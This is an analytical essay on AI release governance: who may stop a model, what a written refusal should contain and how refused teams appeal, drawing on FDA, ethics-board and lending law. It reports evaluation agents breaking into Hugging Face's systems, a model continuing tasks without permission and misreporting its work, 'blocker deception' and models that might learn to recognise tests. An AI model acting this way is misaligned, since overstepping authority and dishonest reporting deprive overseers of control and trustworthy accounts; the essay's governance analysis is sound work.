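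In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic model risks. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), which summarised that report, senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with separate people responsible for biological risks and cybersecurity. On 18 August, OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

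Both sides describe much the same arrangement, so the dispute is partly about whether to call it a team. The changes in named responsibilities are clearer. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led the team for about five months, moved to work on AI that improves itself. Johannes Heidecke, the previous head of safety, had left in July, when OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice-president (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). In its reply, OpenAI for the first time publicly named Jain as the executive in charge, but it did not name the leaders for each subject. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, gives both a Head of Preparedness and a Head of Safety Systems the power to propose changes to it. After the summer's moves, outsiders could not tell who held that power.

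Under the 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group determines whether a model has reached a critical threshold, and the leadership decides what to do about it. The Next Web overstates the team's authority when it suggests that the team used to "own" that call. The reorganisation did not change who makes the final decision, but it may have changed the evidence that reaches the group. A specialist whose manager is trying to launch a product may find it harder to report bad news, although this matters less if the specialists do in fact report to the head of safety.

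There is also a reasonable case for spreading risk work across teams, since other staff can ignore a central risk team once it has filed its warnings, and specialists who work beside the engineers may notice problems earlier. About a week after the reported reorganisation, OpenAI announced that Astra might have reached the Critical level, so the process could still produce an unwelcome finding. But staff had probably done much of the work behind that finding under the old arrangement.

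### Decisions that never reach the top

Some of the most important decisions before the Hugging Face attack were about whether to keep running evaluations, not whether to release a model. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI staff responding to suspicious activity traced it to agents in a cybersecurity evaluation, but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations three days later, and the agents then broke into Hugging Face's systems. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the Safety and Security Committee knew about the earlier problems.

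Neither a chief executive nor a committee of part-time directors can approve every restart of a test server, so it seems better to let many people stop work but only a few resume it. On Toyota's production lines, any worker can pull a cord to halt the line without fear of punishment. If OpenAI had given its responders the same power, and had required a more senior person to approve the restart in writing, somebody would have had to consider the agents' behaviour as well as the broken server. That person might still have misjudged the behaviour, since staff had been seeing signs of the agents' communications since May without understanding what they meant.

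### A test of who can say no

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, use the Toyota example in a broader argument about control. They define control as having identifiable people who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and intervene while it still matters, and who are accountable if they fail to. A person who can only warn or recommend does not have control in this sense.

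They ask AI companies to state publicly who inside the organisation can stop a system and who answers for approving it. They also ask who checks from outside, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. Each answer must contain four things:

- a named person with defined authority, not a committee or a job title;
- the date on which the arrangement took effect or will do so;
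- a number that someone else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge;
- a stop that someone has used or has tested under independent observation, or an admission that neither has happened.

No company has answered in this form, but its published material goes some way towards answering the first question. Anthropic and OpenAI compare as follows:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
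|---|---|---|
| Named person | Partly. The chief executive is well known, but the policy identifies the Responsible Scaling Officer only by title | Partly. The chief executive can designate someone else to decide. Kolter chairs the committee that can halt a release |
| Date | 24 February 2026, for version 3.0 | April 2025 for the framework, October 2025 for the agreements |
| Number | None required. The board gets quarterly updates on reported breaches, but the policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish a count | Two formal requests for delay, which became public through a court case |
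| Stop | Used. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public | Used. The committee obtained delays, and the company paused some work on Astra |

OpenAI does slightly better, mainly because a witness had to answer questions under oath, but it still hasn't identified who decided to pause work on Astra. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta dated their 2025 frameworks but referred to councils, executive officers or senior decision-makers instead of individuals, so they fail the first part.

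The number of stops is the hardest part to interpret, because frequent stops could mean that reviewers are vigilant or that teams keep proposing unsafe systems. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore put more weight on the number of decisions that changed after a challenge, before a stop was needed. But a company could inflate that figure by counting trivial changes, so an auditor would need to see a sample of the decisions.

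Naming individuals could also make them too cautious. Surgeons can keep their death rates low by refusing the sickest patients, and an executive who expects personal blame might refuse anything difficult. The paper proposes judging whether the person disclosed the evidence and responded to warnings in writing, whatever the outcome. That would reduce the problem, though people who know that a decision ended badly tend to judge harshly how it was made.

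The proposal draws on theories of governance and fifty older examples of people with the power to refuse or check, such as juries and aircraft inspectors. Its authors acknowledge that the theories don't prove the measures would work, and that several of the older institutions failed badly. Three of the four authors also work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in more companies keeping records of their decisions. The four-part test is still useful as a minimum, because a company that can't say who may stop a release probably hasn't decided who has that authority.

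### Should executives have the last word?

A release decision involves more than the dangers a safety group studies. A model that can find software flaws may help attackers, but it may also help defenders fix the flaws first. Anthropic argues that withholding a model can leave less careful companies to set the pace. A chief executive, who has access to information from the whole company, can weigh these considerations against the specialists' findings. A safety group with a veto might refuse too often, because it would be blamed for a disaster but get no credit for a useful product.

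A single decision-maker is easier to hold responsible than a committee. Executives can also act quickly, and sometimes more cautiously than the rules require, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

The arguments about speed and caution support letting executives stop a model much more than they support letting executives approve one over specialists' objections. Commercial pressure matters most in the second case. A chief executive whose company needs revenue to pay for its next data centre is not a neutral judge of whether to delay its main product. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee also appoints the people who give the advice.

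The argument about weighing benefits is stronger, because if overrides could only block releases, nobody could correct a safety group that was too cautious. But directors could make the final decision instead of executives. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee already has the power to halt a release, and its members have a duty to the mission instead of to shareholders. It mainly lacks a public guarantee that it will hear about an objection in time.

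OpenAI could let the chief executive overrule the Safety Advisory Group only after sending the group's objection to the committee and waiting, say, seven days. If the committee did nothing, the release would go ahead. Anthropic could send its internal reviewers' unresolved objections to its board before a release instead of afterwards. The executives would still make almost every decision, and a release would wait only when their own experts had advised against it.

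## What must a written refusal say?

A director or appeal reviewer who later reviews a refusal has to work from what the board wrote down. If the hospital's board tells the discharge assistant's project team only that the tool is "not approved at this time", the team has nothing specific to fix or dispute. It can't tell whether the doctors found errors, the board ran out of time, or the same tool might pass next month.

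### The parts of a usable refusal

A usable refusal contains:

- the version and the use that the board reviewed, including settings and safeguards;
- the criterion that the system did not meet, in the wording that applied at the time of the test;
- the evidence, and how far the system fell short;
- what would cure the problem, including the test that a repaired version will face;
- what was not in dispute;
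- who decided, and on what authority;
- how to appeal, to whom and by when.

The version matters because small differences in set-up can reverse a result. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside assessment of how far an OpenAI model could help someone misuse biology. With OpenAI's separate filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening, while variants with the full set of safeguards refused them all. A finding that "GPT-6.2 Astra" failed the test would have been true of only one variant. SecureBio could tell OpenAI which variant had failed which test, so OpenAI knew what to repair and supplied an updated variant that refused every request.

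The team can judge from the size of the shortfall whether to adjust the system or abandon it. If the board objects to the use itself, no change to the system will fix the problem, and the refusal should state this so that the team doesn't spend months on repairs.

A refusal should list the points the board accepts, because this makes it harder for the board to raise its objections one at a time. Without such a list, the board could refuse for accuracy in March, for privacy in May and for cost in July, when it could have raised all three in March. If the board stopped its review after the first serious failure, it should also list what it has not yet examined, so that the team doesn't assume those points were accepted.

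### A sample refusal

For the assistant that left something serious out of four summaries in 600, the letter could be short:

> 20 March
>
> To the discharge assistant project team
>
> The deployment review board refuses permission for ward staff to use version 2.3 of the discharge assistant, with the settings in attachment A.
>
> Version 2.3 did not meet the accuracy criterion of 1 March, which requires a one-sided 95% upper bound below 1% on the rate of serious omissions. Our doctors found serious omissions in 4 of 600 summaries (0.67%), which gives an upper bound of about 1.5%. Attachment B identifies the four cases. In three of them, the missing fact was in notes from a ward that the patient had since left.
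>
> We will consider a repaired version after a test on a new sample. It may have at most one serious omission in 600 summaries, or at most 12 in 2,000. You must choose the sample size before anyone draws the sample.
>
> We accept that version 2.3 meets the privacy and security criteria. We will not reopen those points unless a new version or new evidence affects them.
>
> The board made this decision unanimously under section 3 of its remit. You may appeal to the hospital's appeals officer by 3 April. Please identify each finding you dispute and include your evidence.
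>
> Dr Amina Shah, chair

The letter names a likely cause for the vendor to investigate, but approval depends on the repaired version passing the test, not on fixing that cause. If the vendor makes the assistant read notes from earlier wards and the assistant then starts missing allergies, it will fail again.

The team can also work out whether an appeal is worthwhile. Suppose it finds that one "missing" appointment had been cancelled before the patient went home. The doctors were wrong to count that case, but three omissions in 600 are still too many. The team would have to overturn three of the four findings to pass, so it would probably do better to work on the repair.

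### What the law requires

Several US laws require reasons for a refusal, in varying detail. Under 45 CFR 46.109, an ethics board that rejects a study on human volunteers must give the investigator "a statement of the reasons for its decision" and a chance to respond in person or in writing. If the board asks for changes instead, it must notify the investigator in writing but doesn't have to explain them. Boards ask for changes much more often than they reject studies, so they don't have to give reasons for most of their objections.

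Under 5 USC 555(e), part of the Administrative Procedure Act, a federal agency that denies a written request made in connection with its proceedings must promptly give notice with "a brief statement of the grounds for denial". The agency may omit the statement if it is affirming an earlier denial or if the denial is self-explanatory. An internal review board would do well not to copy the second exception, because refusals tend to seem self-explanatory to the people who wrote them.

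Under 12 CFR 1002.9, a lender that refuses credit must give its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The lender can't just say that the applicant didn't meet its internal standards or that the applicant's credit score was too low. A review board's "did not meet our safety bar" is much like the first of these answers. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed changes to the regulation in November 2025, but they concerned discrimination and would not change the duty to give reasons.

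The credit rule still requires less detail than a team would need to repair an AI system. According to the official commentary, the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is a sufficient reason. The applicant learns which criterion they failed, but not by how much or what would be enough next time.

The FDA's complete response letter, which it sends when it will not approve a drug application in its present form, comes closest to a full written refusal. Under 21 CFR 314.110, the letter must describe all the specific deficiencies the agency has identified and, when possible, recommend how the company could fix them. The company can then resubmit the application, withdraw it or request the opportunity for a hearing. If it does none of these within a year, the FDA may treat the application as withdrawn.

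But even a complete response letter may not cover every problem with an application. If the data are too weak to support approval, the FDA can send the letter before it has inspected factories or reviewed the proposed labelling. That saves work on a drug that may never reach the market, but the company may face new objections after it has fixed the first ones.

### Do refusal letters give the reasons?

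*Justification and Authority in Institutional Review Board Decision Letters* (Clapp, Gleason and Joffe, 2017) analysed letters from US ethics boards that oversee biomedical and health-behaviour research. The boards often demanded changes without giving reasons. They supplied replacement wording, gave a procedural instruction or asked for missing information, and the researcher had to guess the ethical or legal concern. When the boards did give reasons, some were much clearer than others. Clapp and colleagues concluded that the boards' authority came mainly from their position as gatekeepers, because researchers had to comply whether or not they were persuaded.

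Some of these demands probably needed no reason. A researcher who has left out a consent form doesn't need to be told why the board wants to see it. But a demand to exclude pregnant women or change the payment to volunteers needs a reason, because it alters the research and the researcher may know a better way to address the concern. The study examined what boards wrote, so it can't show whether better reasons would have led to better research.

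FDA letters are more detailed, but for a long time the public mostly depended on companies to describe them. *Comparison of Content of FDA Letters not Approving Applications for New Drugs and Associated Public Announcements from Sponsors* (Lurie et al., BMJ, 2015) compared 61 complete response letters from 2008 to 2013 with the companies' press releases. The letters contained 687 separate statements about deficiencies, an average of about 11 per letter. The press releases matched 93 of them, or 14%.

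Companies issued no press release for 11 of the letters, and for another 13 they issued one that matched nothing in the letter. The FDA called for a new clinical trial of safety or effectiveness in 32 letters, and companies disclosed this in 19 of those cases. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, but only one of the press releases mentioned this.

In their press releases, companies disclosed only 16% of the statements about effectiveness and 15% of those about safety, hardly more than the overall figure. They were therefore leaving out more than the minor points a company could reasonably omit. Lurie and colleagues worked at the FDA and had access to letters that outsiders could not see, so nobody else could easily have done the study.

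In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 complete response letters from 2020 to 2024 for products it later approved. Many of the letters were already public in the approval files. A more informative release in September contained 89 letters from 2024 onwards, for applications that were still pending or that companies had withdrawn. The agency also promised to publish future letters soon after sending them. It removes trade secrets and personal information before publication.

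Investors and patients can now compare a company's announcement with the FDA's refusal letter, and other companies can learn what the FDA objects to before they design their own trials. AI developers have no equivalent letter, because the same company builds the model, refuses to release it and writes the announcement.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. Zeff (2026) called this a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, the Wall Street Journal report that broke the news.

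Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the company's reasons in a statement quoted in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026). Jain said that the model had improved in areas such as "laziness" but "didn't quite meet the bar" on "staying within scope and authorization" or on how it told users about the work it had done. Zeff reports in more detail that the model continued tasks without asking for permission, sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe, and wasn't always honest about what it had or hadn't done.

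That is considerably better than "not approved at this time". Compared with a full refusal, though, much was still missing:

| Element | Was it public? |
|---|---|
| Version and use | Partly. OpenAI named the model and cancelled its release, but did not specify the version tested or whether staff could keep using it |
| Criterion | Partly. Jain named two areas but no passing score |
| Evidence and gap | Partly. The model did worse than its predecessor in both areas, but OpenAI gave no figures |
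| Cure | No. OpenAI would work on the safety of later models instead |
| Not in dispute | Partly. The model was less "lazy", wrote better and completed more difficult tasks without help |
| Who decided | No. Jain explained the decision but did not identify who made it |
| Appeal | No |

The project team may have received a much fuller document, and OpenAI has no obvious reason to publish its internal appeal route. OpenAI's omission of the scores is harder to excuse, because it had published similar ones for the predecessor. Its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time in a test of scope, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's other figure for Sol, 56%, seems to come from the same test or a closely related one, so a refusal needs to name the exact measure as well as the score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026)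 also includes tests of whether the model respects warnings and whether it deceives users when its search tool is broken. An outsider would want GPT-6.1 Astra's results on the same tests.

Press reports disagreed on whether OpenAI had refused to release its latest model or only delayed it. The Associated Press report *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) described a delay, while *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI would not release the model. OpenAI's plan to focus on later models fits a refusal better. A written decision would have settled the matter with one sentence stating whether the release was refused or delayed.

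The missing scores became more important seven weeks later, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. According to the company's summary, reproduced in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), both did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. This sounds much like one of the two reasons for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. The new models' omissions may have been much rarer or less serious, or OpenAI may have accepted a fault in November that it had refused in September. Readers could have told which if they had been given the earlier model's scores and the passing mark.

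OpenAI publishes this kind of detail for models it releases. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception", and its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on respecting warnings and avoiding deception for GPT-6.1 Terra, which is in the same series as the cancelled model. For the model OpenAI refused to release, the public got a few sentences in the press. They came the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when OpenAI had an interest in appearing careful, and figures would have made the explanation easier to trust.

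Jackson credits OpenAI for the cancellation but argues that a private company shouldn't decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. A regulator that took over the decision would also need to know how the last model had failed before it could judge whether the next one was good enough.

### Legal exposure

A company's lawyers may want a written refusal to contain as little as possible. If the company later releases a similar model and somebody is harmed, a signed refusal stating that the earlier model deceived users could show that the company knew about the danger.

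A vague refusal letter gives a company limited legal protection, because the test results exist anyway and a US court can usually order the company to hand them over. A precise letter may even help the company by showing which version had the fault and what the company did about it. Lenders give rejected applicants specific reasons, even though applicants can use them in discrimination claims. A company faces the greatest legal risk when it overrides a refusal and releases the system without fixing it, and it should have to explain that decision.

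Lawyers can improve a refusal by checking that it keeps to what the testers observed. "In 14 of 200 sessions, the model reported running a test that it had not run" is easier to defend and more useful to the team than "the model is dishonest".

### Security details

Some of the evidence behind a refusal would help an attacker. If a board refuses a coding agent because testers found a way to make it reveal passwords, someone could misuse a full description of the method, even if it were shared only inside the company.

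The board can put the method in a restricted attachment and use the main letter to identify the criterion, the number of failures and their severity. The people repairing the agent would get the attachment. An appeal reviewer must also be able to read it, because otherwise the board could protect any weak finding by calling the evidence sensitive. The board should record who decided to restrict the attachment and when someone will reconsider that decision.

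Public disclosure can wait until after the repair. SecureBio gave OpenAI its preliminary findings on 30 October and its final report on 13 November, then published its summary on 2 December, about two weeks after the release. By the time readers learned that an early variant had a weakness, OpenAI had already supplied an improved one. Waiting won't work if nobody can fix the weakness or if it also affects systems already in use. In those cases, the public version may have to omit more.

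### Teaching teams to pass the test

The most serious objection to detailed refusals is that a team can use one to pass review without making the system safer. If the hospital's vendor receives the four failed summaries, it can correct those four and change nothing else. Teams under pressure to launch may do this without meaning to cheat, because the listed failures are the only ones they know about.

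For the hospital, the new sample largely solves the problem, so the board can be open about all the evidence from the old test.

Frontier developers can't replace their tests so easily. A realistic test of whether an agent exceeds its authority may take weeks to build, and training the model on the scenarios it failed may teach it to behave well only in scenarios of that kind. A model trained not to deceive might learn to recognise the test, or to mislead users in ways the graders don't notice. Even SecureBio's apparently successful case leaves some doubt, because a variant that refuses every request in one test may have learned a general rule or something much narrower. Testing it on different requests of the same type is the only way to tell.

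A vague refusal avoids this problem, but the team can't fix a fault it doesn't know about. It seems better for the board to share only part of the evidence. It could give the team the criterion, the scores and perhaps a fifth of the failed cases, chosen to show each type of failure, and keep the rest hidden for the retest, which would also include some new cases. If the team disputes the scoring of cases it hasn't seen, the appeal reviewer can examine them on its behalf. The board would have to replace any case the team sees during the appeal.

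## How does a refused team appeal?

The hospital's refusal letter gives the discharge assistant's project team until 3 April to appeal. The team checks the four failed summaries and finds that one "missing" item was a follow-up appointment the clinic had cancelled before the patient went home. The vendor is working on a repaired version of the assistant.

A team is appealing if it argues that the board was wrong about version 2.3. The appeal should go to someone outside the board, who looks at the evidence the board had. If the team instead offers a better version with new test results, it is resubmitting, and the resubmission goes back to the board as a new case.

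### What the team may argue

The hospital must first decide who may appeal. The project team has an obvious claim because it received the refusal. The vendor knows the software best but has the most to gain from approval, so the hospital could accept evidence from the vendor but require the team to sign the appeal. Staff who object to an approval need a separate process.

Most complaints about a refusal fall under one of these grounds:

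| Ground | What the team might argue | What happens if the appeal body agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong facts | The doctors counted a cancelled appointment as missing | It corrects the count and applies the criterion again |
| Misapplied criterion | The board calculated a 99% bound, but the criterion calls for 95% | It recalculates the result |
| Outside the remit | The board also objected to the licence fee, which is not among its listed grounds | It strikes out that reason and checks whether the others are enough |
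| Unfair procedure | One of the scoring doctors is developing a rival tool | It sends the case back for other doctors to score |

A refused team should not be able to appeal on the ground that a criterion is too strict. If the appeal body could relax a criterion for one team, the pass mark would depend on who appealed. A team that objects to a criterion can instead ask whoever sets the criteria to change it for future tests.

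The hospital also needs to define what counts as a refusal. In 2015 the FDA proposed that drug companies could no longer appeal against its reviewers' advice, only against formal actions. Torrente and Yeshua (2015), in *HP&M Asks FDA Not to Narrowly Constrict the Formal Dispute Resolution Process*, objected that the agency had routinely accepted such appeals. The FDA adopted the limit anyway, reasoning that companies are free to ignore advice. Inside one organisation, though, a team may drop a project because the board's chair tells it informally that the proposal "won't get through". The team should then have the right to demand a formal decision, which it can appeal.

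The refusal should stay in force during an appeal, since otherwise a team could deploy a system just by appealing. Suddenly withdrawing a system that staff already rely on can also do harm, so unless the danger is severe, the board could postpone the withdrawal until the appeal ends and require extra checks in the meantime.

### Three omissions are still too many

The hospital's appeals officer looks at the patient's record, agrees about the cancelled appointment and reduces the count from four to three. That lowers the upper bound from about 1.5% to about 1.3%, still above the 1% limit, so the appeal fails.

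Correcting the count was still worthwhile. The board's letter had traced three of the four omissions to notes from a ward the patient had since left. The fourth was the cancelled appointment, which was not a real omission. The three real omissions therefore seem to have the same cause, and the vendor can stop looking for another fault.

In May the team submits version 2.4. The letter had offered tests of 600 or 2,000 summaries, but the scoring doctors have time for only 500. The board agrees to this size in writing before anyone draws the sample. The smaller test also allows one omission. An assistant with a true omission rate of 1% would pass it about 4% of the time, which is within the limit set by the criterion.

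The doctors find one omission in the 500 new summaries, which gives an upper bound of about 0.95% on the omission rate. Version 2.4 passes. The refusal of version 2.3 stays on record as correct, because the new result concerns a different version and a different sample.

### Why the team can't just add cases

In April, the team could have suggested the easier option of scoring another 173 summaries from the same month as the original sample. If none of them had an omission, version 2.3 would have met the criterion, with three omissions in 773 summaries.

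An assistant with a true omission rate of 1% has about an 18% chance of producing 173 clean summaries in a row. If another omission turned up, the team could keep asking for more cases. If it could start with 600 summaries, add one at a time up to 2,000, and stop as soon as the bound dropped below 1%, an assistant with a true rate of 1% would pass about 14% of the time, nearly three times the 5% the hospital meant to allow. With no limit on the number of summaries, the assistant would eventually pass.

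The calculation of the bound assumes that nobody chose the sample size by looking at the results. Here the team extends the sample after a fail but would never do so after a pass, which gives it extra chances to pass. Statisticians have designed tests that allow several looks at the data and compensate with a stricter limit at each look. The hospital could use one if it chose the test before scoring the first summary.

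### How closely should the appeal body look?

An appeal body can either decide the board's question afresh or check only whether a competent board could reasonably have given the same answer.

Suppose one of the three remaining summaries didn't mention that a patient had stopped taking a mild painkiller. The criterion covers "a changed medicine", and the team argues that stopping a medicine doesn't change it. An officer making a fresh decision might agree, but one checking whether the doctors' classification was reasonable would probably let it stand, since many doctors would call this a change.

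When a criterion is testable, the choice between a fresh decision and a check for reasonableness seldom affects the result. Nobody can reasonably calculate a bound below 1% from three omissions in 600, and even two would leave it just over the limit. The choice matters much more when a board refuses a system because of a danger that no criterion covers. A fresh decision would let people with less expertise replace the board's view with their own, while a check for reasonableness might let a poor judgement stand because it was not absurd.

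It seems best for the appeal body to make its own decision on facts, arithmetic and the limits of the board's remit, because an outsider can be as reliable as the board on these. For judgements about severe harm, the appeal body could check whether the board considered the relevant evidence and explained its conclusion, and return the case if it didn't.

### How drug companies appeal to the FDA

Drug companies have appealed against the FDA's refusals for decades. The agency's general rule, 21 CFR 10.75, lets an outside party ask an employee's supervisor to review the employee's decision. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Internal agency review of decisions* also lets the employee request the review, or the supervisor start one unprompted. For drugs, the agency has built a more detailed procedure on this rule, called formal dispute resolution. Under the FDA's *Formal Dispute Resolution* (2017),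 an appeal against a refusal runs as follows:

1. The company asks the division that refused the drug to reconsider.
2. If the division doesn't change its mind, the company writes to the next level of management. It describes the dispute, proposes a solution and confirms that it is submitting no new information.
3. A project manager checks that the request meets the procedural rules, then tells the company who will decide and by when.
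4. The deciding official replies within 30 days, either with a decision or with an interim response, such as a request for a meeting. After the meeting, the official has another 30 days.
5. The official grants or denies the appeal in writing. A denial should explain why and may suggest another way to resolve the problem.
6. The company can appeal to each higher level in turn, and finally to the Commissioner, who runs the agency and may decline to hear the case.

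The FDA applies the ban on new information strictly. Even a new analysis of old data counts as new, because the original reviewers might have decided differently if they had seen it. The company must submit such material to the division instead. The hospital's team could use the cancelled appointment in its appeal because the cancellation was already in the patient's record, but it could not have used the results for version 2.4.

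According to the FDA, the supervising official determines the extent of the review. Officials sometimes decide the matter afresh. *Formal Dispute Resolution* (Torrente and Kaur, 2018) describes a case in which the official disagreed with both the company and the division about how to handle missing data and proposed a different method.

### How often do drug appeals succeed?

*Formal Dispute Resolution and the Food and Drug Administration* (Golden, 2020) draws on an FDA staff analysis of appeals to the agency's main drug centre from 2003 to 2014. The centre received about 14 appeals a year, accepted 81% for review, and granted 23 of the 140 it reviewed (16%).

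The most common reason for turning away an appeal was that it contained new information, which belongs in a resubmission. This was true of 44% of the appeals turned away, and 28% came from companies that had not first asked the division to reconsider.

The centre decided simple disputes quickly, but those that went up the hierarchy took most of a year:

| Levels of management that heard the dispute | Share of disputes | Median time |
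|---|---|---|
| One | 79% | 30 days |
| Two | 16% | 211 days |
| Three | 5% | 256 days |

Going higher seldom helped. Among 29 appeals to a higher level, the centre completely overturned the lower decision once.

The low success rate could mean that the divisions usually decide correctly, or that managers are reluctant to overrule their own staff. The figures don't show which explanation is right, because no independent reviewer decided the same cases again.

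They also don't show partial successes. Torrente and Kaur, lawyers whose firm brings these appeals, describe two cases in which the FDA had demanded further trials. On appeal, the agency "denied" both requests but proposed that a committee of outside advisers look at the existing data. The committees voted in favour, and the FDA approved both drugs without new trials. The firm counts seven successes among the nine products it helped with from 2015 to 2018, but by the FDA's method it won three of 12 appeals. The firm takes on only cases it thinks promising and has an interest in making appeals look worthwhile. But it is fair to distinguish between losing an appeal and gaining nothing from it, and the hospital's team also gained something useful from an appeal it lost.

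The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act* report for the 2025 financial year has more recent figures, but it counts the agency's responses instead of appeals, and one appeal can produce several responses. The number of responses fell from 35 in 2020 to seven in 2025. In 2024, the FDA met its 30-day target for 15 of 16 responses, but an interim response also meets the target, so a company can get a response on time and still wait months for a decision.

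### Device appeals and the summary of reasons

Makers of medical devices have firmer deadlines. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requests for supervisory review of certain decisions*, a company has 30 days, without exception, to appeal a "significant decision", such as a refusal to approve a device. The FDA must then decide within 45 days. If the company asks for a meeting, the agency must instead hold it within 30 days and decide within 30 days after that. These limits on the FDA don't apply if it refers the matter to outside experts. For less significant decisions, the company has 60 days to appeal, and the agency can extend that for good cause.

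The supervisor can overturn the decision, uphold it or send it back to the original staff with conditions. The FDA's *Center for Devices and Radiological Health (CDRH) Appeals Processes* (2022) has looser rules on evidence than the drug procedure. A company may add graphs and simple analyses. Substantial new data normally go back to the original reviewers, but the supervisor may accept them to speed up an agreement. This flexibility makes it harder to tell afterwards whether the first decision was wrong or the second was based on better evidence.

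To appeal, a company needs to know why the FDA refused. Section 517A of the main US drug and device law therefore requires the agency to provide a "substantive summary of the scientific and regulatory rationale" for a significant decision, as RAPS's *FDA Finalizes Rule for Appealing CDRH Decisions* reports. According to Golden, the company has to request the summary. But the 30 days to appeal run from the date of the decision, so a company that waits for the summary loses part of that time. An AI review board can avoid this problem by counting the appeal period from the day the team receives the reasons.

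A company that has already appealed through the supervisors can also ask for a dispute resolution panel of outside experts. The panel questions both sides and writes a report that includes any minority views. The head of the device centre or the Commissioner then makes the final decision.

Golden puts the number of device appeals at about 20 a year. The most common route to market alone drew 3,389 applications in 2016. The agency's 2025 paperwork estimate, also titled *Center for Devices and Radiological Health (CDRH) Appeals Processes*, raises the expected number of appeals from 35 to 75 a year because the agency had been receiving more of them. Golden reports a success rate only for drug appeals.

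### Certifiers and research ethics boards

The European Union's AI Act gives AI providers a right to appeal some outside reviewers' decisions. Providers of certain high-risk systems need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to check products. A notified body that refuses a certificate must give detailed reasons. If the training data is at fault, the body must explain what is wrong with it, and the provider must retrain the system before applying again. Article 44 requires an appeal procedure for notified bodies' decisions, including those on certificates they have already issued.

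Article 44 of the EU AI Act doesn't specify who hears the appeal, on what grounds or by when. On the first point, ISO/IEC 17065, an international standard for product certifiers, requires people who took no part in the certification to make or approve the decision on the appeal. Article 44 also applies to only some of the Act's high-risk systems. Providers of most recruitment tools, for example, assess their own systems, so there is no notified body whose decision they could appeal.

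Research ethics boards have several ways to hear appeals without letting university management overrule them. Officials at US universities cannot approve a study that the board has rejected, so an appeal there can succeed only if the board changes its mind or another ethics board approves the study.

In the UK, a researcher who gets an unfavourable opinion from a health service ethics committee can submit a revised application or appeal. On appeal, a different committee with the same expertise reviews the original application and makes a new decision.

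Canada's national policy on research ethics gives researchers the right to have an ethics board reconsider its decision. If they still disagree, the university must let them appeal to a committee that includes no members of the original board. The researcher has to justify the appeal by pointing to a flaw in the procedure or a finding that the policy doesn't support.

An AI developer with several review boards could copy the British arrangement. The second board should see the first board's reasons for refusal, because otherwise a team could keep looking for a more lenient board without anyone noticing.

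### A second chance to apply pressure?

Appeals may favour commercial teams, which have launch dates to meet and the time to argue. Reviewers who must defend every refusal twice may start approving borderline systems to avoid the extra work.

The FDA's record gives this worry some support. Officials granted few appeals, but some companies avoided an expensive trial through a formal denial. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the agency gave in or corrected an excessive demand. Torrente and Kaur, both lawyers, describe three cases. In two of them, outside advisers examined the data before approval, which makes correction more likely, though the lawyers chose which cases to describe.

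Large companies accounted for 23% of the disputes in Golden's figures, while small and medium-sized ones accounted for 67%. Golden suggests that large companies settle more of their disagreements informally. If so, abolishing formal appeals would do little about pressure from the most powerful applicants. In an AI company, a product manager who can't appeal can still call the chair of the review board, and nobody has to write down what they discussed.

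A harder problem is that only refused teams appeal. Suppose a board wrongly refuses five systems and wrongly approves five others. If the appeal body corrects every wrong refusal, the organisation deploys five more systems and still has five wrong approvals. Each appeal decision was right, but the overall process has become more permissive. Approvals should be open to challenge too, because leaving wrong refusals in place would not undo the wrong approvals.

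### Keeping the appeal independent

The FDA sends appeals up its own chain of command. This is tolerable because the agency doesn't sell drugs, although drug company fees help pay for its reviews. Even so, a lawyer quoted in Medtech Insight's *Draft Appeals Guidance Does Not Address Industry’s Main Concerns, Says Device Attorney* complained of conflicts of interest among the people who hear device appeals. In an AI company, an appeal up the chain of command often goes to an executive who is waiting to launch the product.

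The appeal body should therefore be outside the product's chain of command. If executives heard the appeal, they could approve what the board had refused, and a one-directional override would no longer protect the board's decision. The hospital could pair a doctor from another hospital with a statistician, neither of whom reports to the medical director who wants the assistant. A small company could retain an outside expert for the few appeals it gets each year.

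An appeal body that reverses a refusal should give written reasons at least as specific as the board's. It should identify the finding it rejects and the evidence against it, then show why the system meets the criterion once that finding is set aside. A general reason such as "in view of all the circumstances" is not enough. All contact between the team and the appeal body, including telephone calls, should also go on file.

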